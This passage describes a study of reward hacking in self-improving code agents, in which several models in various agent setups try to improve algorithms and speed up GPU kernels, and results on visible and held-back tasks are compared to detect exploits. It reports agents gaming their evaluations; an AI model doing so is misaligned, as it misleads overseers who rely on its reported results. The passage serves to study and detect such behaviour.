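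Researchers can get such a count by examining every run. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts by agents to improve algorithms and to speed up GPU kernels, the task given to the CUDA Engineer. It covers three leading models in five agent configurations and evaluates their code on real tasks held back from the agents. Comparing results on the visible and held-back tasks shows when a program has improved only on the visible ones, even if nobody has worked out how the exploit works.
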